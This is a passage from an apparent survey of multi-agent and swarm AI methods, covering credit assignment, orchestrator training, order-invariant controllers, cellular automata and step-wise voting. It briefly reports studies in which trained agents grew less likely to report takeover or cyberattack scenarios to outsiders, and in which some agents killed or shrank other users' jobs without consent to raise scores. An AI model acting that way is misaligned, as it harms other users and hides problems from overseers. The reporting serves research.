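### Estimating credit, and doing without it

Calculating a member's difference reward requires the score the group would get without that member. When no formula gives that score, someone has to rerun the group without the member, which for a hundred agents means a hundred extra runs for every real one. Results from language-model agents also vary from run to run, so one rerun per member would give a poor estimate.

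Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning therefore train a neural network to estimate credit. One such method, COMA, uses what Cui and colleagues call a "counterfactual baseline". A central network estimates the value of all the agents' actions together. For each agent, COMA subtracts from this value the average estimate over the actions that agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take them, while holding everyone else's actions fixed. This is close to a difference reward, but it compares the agent's action with its usual behaviour instead of its absence.

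Value decomposition, another method in the survey, learns a separate value function for each agent such that the values add up to the group's. Its inventors proposed it as a remedy for lazy agents. However, a plain sum cannot represent the example above. With one agent fixed on B, the other two contribute 10 if both do A, 14 if one does A and the other does C, and 4 if both do C. If these were sums of separate values, the two cases in which they do the same task would have the same total as the two cases in which they do different tasks, but the totals are 14 and 28.

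Cui and colleagues report that a much simpler method, training a single shared policy with an ordinary single-agent algorithm, has repeatedly matched the best results on the usual cooperative benchmarks, where groups are small and noise in the shared score has less chance to build up.

The evidence on purely private scores is less clear. Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, evolved a small neural network with 82 weights to steer a single simulated agent towards scent. Every ten generations, they ran 1,024 copies of the best network together, each leaving scent for the others. The single agent's score levelled off early, but the group's score kept changing. In the run they show in detail, it peaked at around generation 500, when the agents sat still in clusters, then fell as the clusters began to drift. Across ten runs, networks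 that did equally well alone produced groups with very different scores.

Takata and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that over-optimising individuals "almost always" makes the group less effective. The group improved for hundreds of generations while agents were selected only on individual performance, and they did not evolve any agents on the group's score for comparison. Their abstract also links the decline to agents responding less to their sensors, but across the ten runs weaker responses tended to accompany higher group scores. The experiment shows that once agents do well enough alone, rewarding only individual performance leaves the group's performance to chance.

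### Programming the group directly

A designer who knows what the group should compute can avoid rewards. Jacob Beal, Danilo Pianini and Mirko Viroli set out one way to do this, aggregate programming, in 2015. The programmer writes one program for the whole collection of devices, as if it were a single machine spread over space, and the language defines what each device must do to carry it out. Casadei's survey on engineering such groups describes them as "programmable platforms" made of connected devices and sometimes people.

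The basic object is a field, which gives every device a value. "Distance from the exit" is a field, and so is "number of people in the building", which has the same value everywhere. Every device repeatedly reads its sensors and its neighbours' latest messages, computes its own value, and broadcasts the result. The distance field works like the Kilobots' gradient, except that each device adds its measured distance from a neighbour, instead of 1, to that neighbour's value. The Kilobots' programmers worked out their local rule by hand, while an aggregate programmer asks for a distance field and the language supplies the rule.

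Such fields can be combined, for example to count phones. Suppose five phones stand in a line with the exit at one end, so that their distances from it are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each phone adds 1 to whatever total arrives from further out and passes the result to its neighbour nearer the exit. After four exchanges, the phone at the exit has the number 5, which it can send back down the line. If the last phone leaves, the count settles at 4. Viroli and colleagues have proved that, for a large class of aggregate programs, the values settle on the right answer from any starting point once the network and the sensor readings stop changing.

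The phones don't learn, so none of them needs to be given credit. However, the programmer must be able to say how to compute the result. That is possible for counting a crowd or guiding it to an exit, but nobody knows how to write "research this question well" as a combination of distance fields. For that kind of work, companies have gone back to rewards.

### Training the orchestrator of the Kimi swarm

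Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trains its Agent Swarm on the outcome of the whole team's work, but only the orchestrator learns. The orchestrator creates sub-agents, which each take on one piece of the work and whose parameters stay frozen. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says the sub-agents are frozen to avoid the credit assignment problem, since a correct or incorrect final answer does not show how well each sub-agent did. Freezing them makes their outputs part of the orchestrator's environment, like search results. The orchestrator's reward then depends on its own decisions and on chance variation in the sub-agents' work, but not on other members that are learning at the same time.

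The method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, uses this reward:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the quality of the final result. The other two guide the orchestrator early in training. Without help, it tends to fall into "serial collapse", doing everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating sub-agents. It could exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Both terms reward the orchestrator individually for behaviour that the designers expected to help, and either could pull it away from the real goal. The researchers therefore reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only the score for the final result.

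They also limit the orchestrator by "critical steps" instead of total steps. At each stage, they count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the team has taken 53. Adding a sub-agent that takes 5 steps leaves the count at 31, while splitting the 30-step job evenly between two sub-agents lowers it to 16. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) classes this measure as a credit signal for the orchestrator, because it separates real parallel progress from padding. But the measure ignores total computation, so a sub-agent can waste steps without raising the count as long as it is not the slowest.

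In the technical report, training accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel rise together. Moonshot's researchers argue for freezing the sub-agents but do not compare this with training them too. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, reports a speed-up of up to 4.5 times over a single agent. Its help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, describes the method in the later K2.6 model, with up to 300 sub-agents.

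### Training everyone on one score

In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the company General Reasoning tried what Moonshot had avoided and trained a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists together, without estimating what each one contributed. The agents all run on the same model, share files and a message board, and can read one another's full working. The system adds up the rewards that the whole organisation earns before a deadline and compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task. It uses the result as the training signal for every token that every agent wrote, so a specialist that contributed nothing gets the same credit as one that solved the problem.

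The argument about noise implies that this approach should learn slowly, and Zarov and colleagues relied on heavy averaging, with 16 attempts at each task and batches that grew from 200 tasks to as many as 900. All agents share one set of parameters, so each attempt also trains the same policy on the experience of up to nine agents. Like Moonshot, they had to discourage working alone, and they penalised a CEO for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed.

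Over 200 training steps, the teams' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. The trained model with eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points over all 16. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the team scored 39.0% against 23.8%. It did worse than the single model on two of the three software benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where it scored 41.6% against 48.3%. Much of the overall gain came from using more tokens. The result weakens the claim that teams cannot learn without individual credit, but Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual credit, so it is unknown whether that version would have learned faster or better.

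A shared score can also reward agents for helping each other. During training, the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Agents scored only on their own output would have had no incentive to do these reviews.

In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, at every stage of training. But in two of three scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to people outside the team as training continued. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training did not reward outside reporting, though they did not test that explanation. If they are right, better credit assignment would not help, because a difference reward measures only an agent's effect on the group's score, and that score would not include outside reporting.

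### One agent for each user

In the Kimi and Avalon teams, the members work for the same client. Increasingly, agents that work for different people share a calendar, budget or codebase, and each sees only its own user's request. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator that served every user. They ran five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba (not every model in every setting) through 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, without training the agents for the task.

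The gap was widest where researchers shared an overnight budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible total. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30%, against 64% for a single Opus 5 coordinator. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams reached 7% and the Sonnet 5 teams 2%. The teams scored low partly because many agents in the larger ones never acted.

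Some agents improved the group's score by interfering with other users' jobs. The OpenAI and Alibaba models killed or shrank these jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A group score for agents with different owners therefore probably needs to include how fairly they treat one another.

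The coordinator had two advantages, a goal that covered everyone and a view of every request, and the main comparison does not separate them. Remedies tried in a second setting give some idea of which mattered. Four users each needed a code change merged before a release deadline, with time for only some of the changes. Teams achieved 81% (Opus 5) and 78% (Sonnet 5) of the best possible value, against 92% and 93% for the coordinator. When the agents learned the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent dropped the last change at the outset, both teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order and no lead. Those agents still worked for separate users, so they had mostly lacked knowledge of what the group valued.

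A clinic with a full calendar gave a similar result. Each agent had to get one urgent patient seen in time and rebook anyone who lost a slot. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when every agent was told not to accept substitutes for a same-day visit, to act on information that came through other callers, and to book before ending the call. A coordinator with the same instructions might have improved as well. For every model but one, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could, probably because all the agents could coordinate by reading the shared calendar and patient notes, a form of stigmergy.

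Messages mattered more when agents ordered food or booked trips for a group, and there the teams failed because of timing. When one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request went out to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of runs, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Like the two agents that left task A together, it acted before it could take account of what another agent had done. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73.1% of the cases for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when the cases were rerun without the check.

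## Identical units with one shared controller

With parameter sharing, every unit runs a copy of one policy, so adding a unit only means running one more copy. If an engineer instead trained a separate policy for each of a robot's six legs, there would be no policy for a seventh. Sharing also lets a single set of parameters learn from all six legs at each training step. The difficulty is combining the units' results, because the method has to work for any number of units in any order.

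### Why shuffling changes nothing

In an ordinary network, each input's weight depends on its position in the list. Suppose three sensors read 1, 4 and 5, and the weights are 3, 1 and −2. The result is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3. If someone swaps the cables and the readings arrive as 5, 1 and 4, the result is 15 + 1 − 8 = 8, although only the wiring has changed. There would be no weight for a fourth sensor.

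An order-invariant network applies one function f to every input, adds up the results, and passes the total to a second function g:

y = g(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N))

Sums and means don't depend on the order of their terms and can have any number of them. Taking a mean also keeps the result from growing with N.

Attention, the central operation in large language models, is a weighted mean whose weights depend on the inputs. Each unit computes a key, k_i = f_k(x_i), and a value, v_i = f_v(x_i). The network then compares every key with a query q:

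y = w₁v₁ + … + w_N·v_N, where w_i = exp(q·k_i) / (exp(q·k₁) + … + exp(q·k_N))

In a language model, every word produces its own query, so shuffling the words shuffles the outputs too. If the query is instead the same set of numbers for every input, there is one output, and shuffling the words does not change it.

To keep the arithmetic easy, let q = 1, k_i = ln x_i and v_i = x_i. Each reading's weight is then its share of the total.

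| Readings, in order of arrival | Attention weights | Attention output | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 + 1.6 + 2.5 = 4.2 | −3 |
| 5, 1, 4 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 2.5 + 0.1 + 1.6 = 4.2 | 8 |
| 5, 1, 4, 2 | 5/12, 1/12, 4/12, 2/12 | 46/12 ≈ 3.8 | No weight for the fourth |

Each joint of a robot needs its own command, which a single summary cannot provide. The usual solution is to give every unit both its own input and the summary. For example, if each command is the reading minus the summary, readings of 1, 4 and 5 with a summary of 4.2 produce commands of −3.2, −0.2 and 0.8. Swapping two readings swaps their commands.

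The drawback is that the network's input no longer shows where a reading came from. A reading of 4 is the same input whether it comes from the left knee or the right. Designers have to give each unit some other way to determine what it is, and the systems below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Shuffled senses

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, used attention with fixed queries to build controllers that keep working when their sensors are scrambled. Each sensor reading, or each 6 × 6-pixel patch of a video game screen, goes to its own copy of a small network. Each copy identifies its signal from the signal's recent history and the controller's last action. The last action helps because a walking robot's joint angles all vary in similar ways, but only one responds directly to a command to the left knee.

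The table gives average scores. In the last column, the experimenters reshuffled the inputs every 100 steps while the controller was running.

| Task | Baseline | Baseline, inputs shuffled | Tang and Ha, one order per run | Tang and Ha, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole (5 readings) | 593 | 38 | 472 | 242 |
| Four-legged walking robot (28 readings) | 2,700 | 232 | 2,576 | 2,406 |
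| Pong (196 patches, best score 21) | Not reported | Not reported | 21 | −10 |
| Car racing (256 patches) | 901 | Not reported | 801 | 768 |

Tang and Ha's controllers score a little lower than the baselines when the order of the signals never changes, because the copies need time at the start of each run to identify their signals. The pole scores vary by more than 400 from run to run, so the gap on that task is uncertain. Frequent reshuffling forces the copies to identify their signals again. With a new order every 25 steps, the Pong player lost almost every point, while the walking robot still scored 2,053.

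The pole controller, which trained with five inputs, also accepted ten. It scored 461 when the extra five were pure noise, against 137 for an ordinary network trained with ten useful inputs. It needed no retraining, but Tang and Ha halved the attention layer's output by hand, because this version adds up the messages without dividing by their number.

The racing controller coped with some changes unrelated to order. Tang and Ha replaced the green grass around the track with four different pictures. The baseline scored below zero on all four, while their controller scored between 171 and 661. A stronger baseline, which randomised the look of the images in training, did better than their controller on one background (709 against 503) and about as well on another.

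The study's main weakness is that none of these baselines was trained on shuffled inputs. A network with a memory could learn from such training to identify its inputs, at least when there are only five of them and 120 possible orders. With 28 inputs there are about 3 × 10²⁹ orders, so building the tolerance into the design makes more sense. The design doesn't cover outputs, so the controller fails if someone swaps the cables to the motors. Tang and Ha expect that fixing this would require feedback such as a reward.

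### Reacting to the average neighbour

For a crowd of separate agents, the same idea leads to mean-field learning, in which each agent reacts to the average action of its neighbours. If agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each action matters, so the almost ten million joint actions of ten agents with five options each, mentioned earlier, shrink to 1,001 cases. A mean-field agent receives only the share of its neighbours choosing each action, which is five numbers whether it has ten neighbours or ten thousand.

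In reinforcement learning, an agent often estimates the value Q of an action a_i given what it observes, o_i, and what everyone else does. The mean-field version replaces everyone else with their average action, ā_i:

Q(o_i, a_i, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Q(o_i, a_i, ā_i)

Each agent's choice depends on the average, and the average depends on all the choices, so the algorithm has the agents respond to the latest average, recomputes it, and repeats until it settles. The alignment rule in boids, which matches a bird's heading to those of nearby birds, is a hand-written rule of the same kind.

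The approximation improves as the group grows. If each neighbour goes left with a probability of one half, the share going left typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points with ten neighbours, and by 1.6 points with a thousand. A policy trained in a small group should therefore receive similar but less variable inputs in a large one.

Averages also hide information about individual neighbours. If half the neighbours swerve left and half swerve right, the average is straight ahead. A drone on a collision course needs the position of one particular neighbour. Identical agents that see the same average may also all respond the same way, like the nine language-model agents that all chose service A when two of them should have chosen B. Cui and colleagues add that shared policies can be hard to train.

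Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies*, tested what happens when the number of agents changes after training. The agents were simulated limbs, cylinders with a motor at one end, and all ran the same network. Six of them fell to the ground in a heap. Each could turn its motor, attach a nearby limb with a magnet, or let go. Each limb summed messages from the limbs attached to it, so this was not a mean-field method. Limbs that joined up shared a reward, which was the height of the tallest point in one task and the distance travelled in the other.

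| Task | 6 limbs, as in training | 12 limbs | 4 limbs | Best single network, 6 limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 17,518 | 19,796 | 10,839 | 5,351 |
| Moving | 8.71 | 5.47 | 6.64 | 2.96 |

The same policy ran with twice as many limbs and still beat the single networks, which only work with a fixed number of limbs. A tower of 12 limbs could be twice as tall as a tower of 6, but the score rose by only 13%. In the moving task, 12 limbs did worse than 6.

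The single networks were also a weak baseline. They did well with up to three limbs but poorly with four to six, because each added limb gives the network more inputs and outputs to handle. When Pathak and colleagues retrained a single network on four limbs for the standing task, it scored 7,356, compared with 10,839 for the shared policy, which had no training on four limbs. So part of the shared policy's advantage is that it is easier to train. Doubling the group is also a small step compared with the jump from one agent to 1,024 in Takata and colleagues' scent-following experiment.

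### One controller for many bodies

The next step was a single controller for bodies of different shapes. In *One Policy to Control Them All*, Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020) placed the same module at every limb of simulated two-dimensional walkers, hoppers, humanoids and cheetahs. Each module reads its limb's position, speed and range of movement, and sets the torque of its motor. It also exchanges messages of 32 numbers with the modules on adjoining limbs. In the best version, messages travel from the feet and hands up to the torso and back down.

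Huang and colleagues removed limbs to make variants of each body, 12 walkers, 8 humanoids and 15 cheetahs in all. They trained on 80% of the variants and kept the rest for testing. The baseline was a single network trained on the same bodies, with zeros filling the unused inputs and a label identifying the body. It did poorly on every collection. The shared modules learned to walk with most of the bodies and controlled the held-out ones without further training. On a single body they had no clear advantage. One walker scored 3,215 with the modules and 3,593 with an ordinary network, a difference well within the variation between runs.

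The resemblance to a swarm is limited. One-way messages worked for some walkers but failed for those with two or three limbs. With two-way messages, the torso's module collects information from the whole body and sends instructions back, so in effect it becomes a central controller, although nobody designed it as one. The held-out bodies also closely resembled the training bodies, since all were made by removing limbs from the same few originals.

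### Does the body's wiring help?

Huang and colleagues sent messages along the robot's joints, assuming this structure was useful. In *My Body is a Cage* (2020), Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested that assumption by changing which limbs exchanged messages. A star, which connects every limb directly to a central one regardless of the body's shape, did as well as following the joints. Arranging the limbs in a line did worse, probably because messages had to pass through more limbs and lost information at each one. NerveNet, an earlier controller that also passed messages along the joints, did about equally well with every arrangement they tried.

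They then removed the wiring altogether. Their controller, Amorpheus, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which every limb can attend directly to every other. It clearly beat the shared modules on nearly all the collections of bodies. Its average was also higher on five of seven held-out bodies, but those results varied a great deal between the three training runs. For a six-limbed walker, Amorpheus averaged 1,171 against 729, with a standard error of 833.

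These results count against local interaction, one of the four marks of a swarm, but not against parameter sharing, because Amorpheus also applies the same parameters to every limb. It still uses some information about the body, since each limb's input includes its type and its position relative to the torso. This lets the network distinguish a left leg from a right one.

Later work suggests that the wiring does help if it doesn't restrict which limbs can exchange information. *RecMorph* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the body's structure only to order the limbs, following each branch to its end before starting the next. A small network then passes along this list in both directions, carrying a running summary, so every limb receives information from the whole body. The computation grows in proportion to the number of limbs. With attention it grows with the square of that number, so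 going from 12 limbs to 30 raises the number of pairs from 144 to 900.

Rao and colleagues trained RecMorph on 100 simulated bodies with up to 12 limbs. They compared it with nine other controllers, most of them built for many bodies, on five tasks, including flat ground, slopes and obstacles. RecMorph had the highest average on every task, by margins from 4.9% (flat ground) to 48.1% (slopes), and was the fastest to run on flat ground. These margins somewhat overstate its advantage because each comparison uses whichever of three RecMorph versions did best on that task. RecMorph also controlled bodies with up to 30 limbs. Its result depends on the order of the list, so Rao and colleagues shuffled the order of branches during training. Order-invariant networks were meant to make such shuffling unnecessary.

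### A thousand robots in training

The largest recent gains have come from training on more bodies. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs and set aside a fifth of them for testing. The controller describes each joint by its mechanical properties and motor, then adds up the joints' readings using weights derived from those descriptions. This is the order-invariant sum from the start of the section, and the descriptions let the network distinguish the joints.

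Performance on the held-out robots could double as the share of training robots used rose from 5% to 100%. The gains levelled off at about 100 bodies for four- and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids. Adding bodies helped more than adding data from a few bodies. The final policy controlled two real robots it had never trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1. The Go2 walked with a stable limp when the experimenters cut the range of motion of one knee by 20%.

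The resource savings come only after training. The team first trained a separate expert for each robot, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors, and then spent a week training a single network to imitate the experts. An engineer who needs to control only one robot would do better to train one expert.

In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) went further by varying 50 real robot designs into as many as 10 million bodies during a training run. Their policy also worked on real robots it had not been trained on. Rao and colleagues got similar results on a smaller scale. One RecMorph policy completed 40 trials on two types of real four-legged robot without a fall. In simulation across four types, its speed errors were 43.5% smaller than those of networks each trained on a single type.

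*Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) found that adding memory to shared modules also improved their control of unseen bodies. This fits Tang and Ha's result, since a unit that remembers how its limb has responded can infer properties that aren't given in its input.

### Cells that regrow a picture

Neural cellular automata share parameters among many more units, each much simpler. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, using only their own state and their neighbours'. In the classic examples a person writes the rule, but in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) learned it by training a network to grow a given picture, such as a small lizard, from a single cell.

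Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three are its colour, one marks whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no set meaning and serve as signals between cells. At every step, a cell does the following:

1. It reads its own 16 numbers and measures how each one changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the 3 × 3 block around it, which gives 48 numbers.
2. It feeds these to a network of about 8,000 parameters, the same for every cell, which returns 16 changes.
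3. It adds the changes to its state with a probability of one half, and otherwise waits. No common clock keeps the cells in step.

*On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) writes the rule as x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + f_θ(X_i(t)), where X_i is the state of cell i's neighbourhood and θ denotes the shared parameters. The rule works on a grid of any size, but the neighbours' order matters because a cell has to tell left from right. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues showed this by rotating the directions in which cells measure change, which made the same rule grow a rotated picture.

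In the first experiment, the program let the pattern grow for 64 to 96 steps, compared it with the target pixel by pixel, and adjusted the parameters. When run longer, some of the patterns died out and others grew without stopping. In the second experiment, training often restarted from patterns that had already grown, so the rule also had to maintain the picture. The team then cut away half of each finished pattern, or a square from the middle. Some patterns partly recovered, and the lizard recovered well, although its training had not involved damage. Other rules trained in the same way did not repair their patterns as well.

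In the third experiment, the team erased random circles from some of the patterns during training. The new rules repaired damage much more reliably, even rectangular cuts that were not part of the training. This tests flexibility as defined earlier, but the evidence consists of animations, with no recovery rates and no comparison with an ordinary image-repair program. The results suggest that local rules can learn to repair a picture, and that most of the reliability comes from training on damage. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) also trained automata to repair textures and found recovery less reliable as the damaged area grew.

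Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* (2025) describes an experiment that helps explain the robustness. Sebastian Risi, Michael Levin and Ben Hartl gave an automaton a memory, so that it could reproduce a picture either by storing it pixel by pixel or by learning a rule. It stored the picture when trained without noise, but noise in training led it to learn a rule, and it then learned a new picture much faster.

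Researchers have since applied neural cellular automata to medical images, textures and computer vision on small embedded devices, according to the survey *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). Some also hope that automata will save energy, because connections between distant parts of a chip use a lot of power. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google predicted to Quanta Magazine that a computer organised like an automaton would be "vastly more efficient". An earlier attempt at such hardware failed commercially. Ha and Tang recount that cellular neural networks, analogue circuits in which each cell interacts only with its neighbours, led to thousands of papers and at least two hardware start-ups before almost vanishing from AI research after 2006. They mainly blame the difficulty of programming the circuits.

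### New tasks

The systems in this section adapt to new sizes, orders and shapes, but rarely to new tasks. Pathak and colleagues trained separate policies for standing and moving, Tang and Ha trained a new controller for each game, and Rao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of their five tasks. The thousand simulated robots all learned only to walk at a commanded speed.

Researchers have applied neural cellular automata to many tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and multiplying matrices, but usually with a new rule for each. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review, describes one small-scale exception by Guichard and colleagues, in which extra internal signals let one rule grow several different shapes from a single cell. Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata* continues training its automata while they run, replacing the fixed shared rule with several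 that keep changing.

For robots, *Knowledge Diversion for Efficient Morphology Control and Policy Transfer* (2025) tries to separate what a controller learns about bodies from what it learns about tasks, so that engineers can recombine the parts. It had to extend the standard benchmark of simulated bodies to test transfer between tasks. It also points out that when earlier researchers compressed a transformer into a small, fast network, the small network did not generalise well to new bodies.

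Copies of one language model are interchangeable units too, and they do take on new tasks. But a single copy already has that ability, which comes from training on an enormous variety of text.

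## Dividing a task into tiny steps and voting on each

Many copies of one language model may still improve reliability on long jobs, where errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps the probability is about 0.004%. A better model only postpones the problem, since an agent that is right 99.9% of the time per step still completes 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time.

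Voting can correct a step before its error spreads. If three agents do the same step, each is right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right with probability 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 99.97%. With a vote at each step, all 100 steps of a task come out right 97% of the time, using three times the computation of a single agent. The agents have to vote at every step. If each did all 100 steps alone and they voted only on the finished results, at least two would be right 30% of the time, which is worse than one agent.

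### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to its limit with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes to the third of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks needs 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, reports that researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond eight disks, even when they had tokens left.

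MAKER has three parts:

1. One step per agent. Each agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, which goes into the next agent's prompt. It never sees the earlier history, so old text can't confuse it.
2. First-to-ahead-by-k voting. An ordinary program puts the same step to fresh copies of the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, three identical answers settle the step at once, but after one stray vote the winner needs four.
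3. Red flags. The program throws away any answer that is too long or badly formatted and asks another copy. Programmers usually repair a badly formatted answer, but Meyerson and colleagues found that bad formatting often went with muddled reasoning.

The agents are interchangeable, and each uses only the information it needs for its own move. Each also acts on the position the previous agent left, which is a simple kind of stigmergy. But a central program passes the position along and counts the votes, and every prompt includes the plan, so the solution doesn't emerge the way a flock does.

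### The mathematics of the vote

Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability p and, as the worst case, every wrong agent gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win instead, and that reversed sequence is ((1−p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. The right answer therefore wins with probability

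1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

If the whole task has s steps and each agent handles m of them, there are s/m votes to win, and the whole task succeeds with probability

P = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

Rearranging this gives the smallest k that reaches a target success rate t, rounded up to a whole number:

k_min = ⌈ ln(t^(−m/s) − 1) / ln((1−p)/p) ⌉

For the 20-disk puzzle with one step per agent, the chance of a perfect run is:

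| Right answers per step | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 34% | 98.9% |

Longer tasks need few extra votes per step. At 99.9% accuracy per step, raising k by one divides the chance of a wrong decision by 999. A puzzle a thousand times longer, with about a billion steps, would therefore need k = 4 instead of k = 3. In general, k grows with the logarithm of s.

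Each call extends the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 votes on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. With s steps at a price of c per call, the total cost is about c·s·k/(2p − 1). Since k grows as ln s, the cost grows as s ln s. The 20-disk puzzle needs about 3.15 million calls at 99.9% accuracy per step.

If an agent handles m steps at once, its vote counts for the right answer only if all m steps are right. The cost then becomes

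c·s·k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))

where c is the price of writing out one step. The new factor, 1/p^(m−1), grows exponentially with m. At 99% per step it is 1.1 for blocks of 10 steps, 2.7 for blocks of 100 and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000, because long answers can go wrong in so many ways that few of them match. The formula assumes that agents vote on whole blocks. A program could instead let agents write several steps and still count votes on each step separately, which would avoid much of this cost.

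### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of steps. These rates hardly changed as they added disks, and small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones.

They then compared the projected cost of the whole job, which depends on both the price of a call and the number of calls. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost of the commercial models, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. Even an error-free model would need a million calls, one per step, and with the more expensive reasoning models those calls alone would cost more than GPT-4.1 mini with voting. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

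With k = 3 and a limit of 750 tokens per answer, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One perfect run does not establish the 99.9% success rate in the table, since a system that succeeded half the time could easily produce one. The number of undecided steps is better evidence for the theory, because it fell exponentially from one voting round to the next, as predicted.

The red flags mattered because some steps were much harder than others. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but their errors tended to fall on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. This happened much more often when the length limit was loose and a program repaired bad formatting.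 Discarding the suspect answers removed many of these double errors.

A pilot test had not revealed the problem. GPT-4.1 mini went through the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. But a pilot of that size could miss a problem affecting three steps in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. Disk 1 had just moved, so the agent had to make the only legal move with another disk, putting disk 2 on disk 13. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top. Many agents read one list from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be the top disk of a peg that had disk 2 on top, and moved disk 13 there. Some of them then wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. Votes counted together only if they matched exactly, so the votes for this mistake were split between two answers, which helped the right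 answer. Meyerson and colleagues later drew more samples and confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing.

### When the voters share a mistake

If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five copy one voter's answer half the time and vote independently otherwise, the majority is right about 77% of the time (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84%). With the same copying, even thousands of voters could not do better than 85%.

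MAKER's voters are copies of one model with the same prompt, so what confuses one is likely to confuse the others. If the model's success rate on a step is below 50%, voting lowers it further. At 40%, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10. One such step is enough to ruin a task, even if the average success rate across steps is high.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a row. They gave the models the winning strategy, allowed no tools, and had each agent do one step. They tested this with and without MAKER's voting rule at k = 3, and did not use red flags. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, solved the whole puzzle.

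| Pieces per side (moves) | One step per agent | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (195) | 0% | 20% | 100% |
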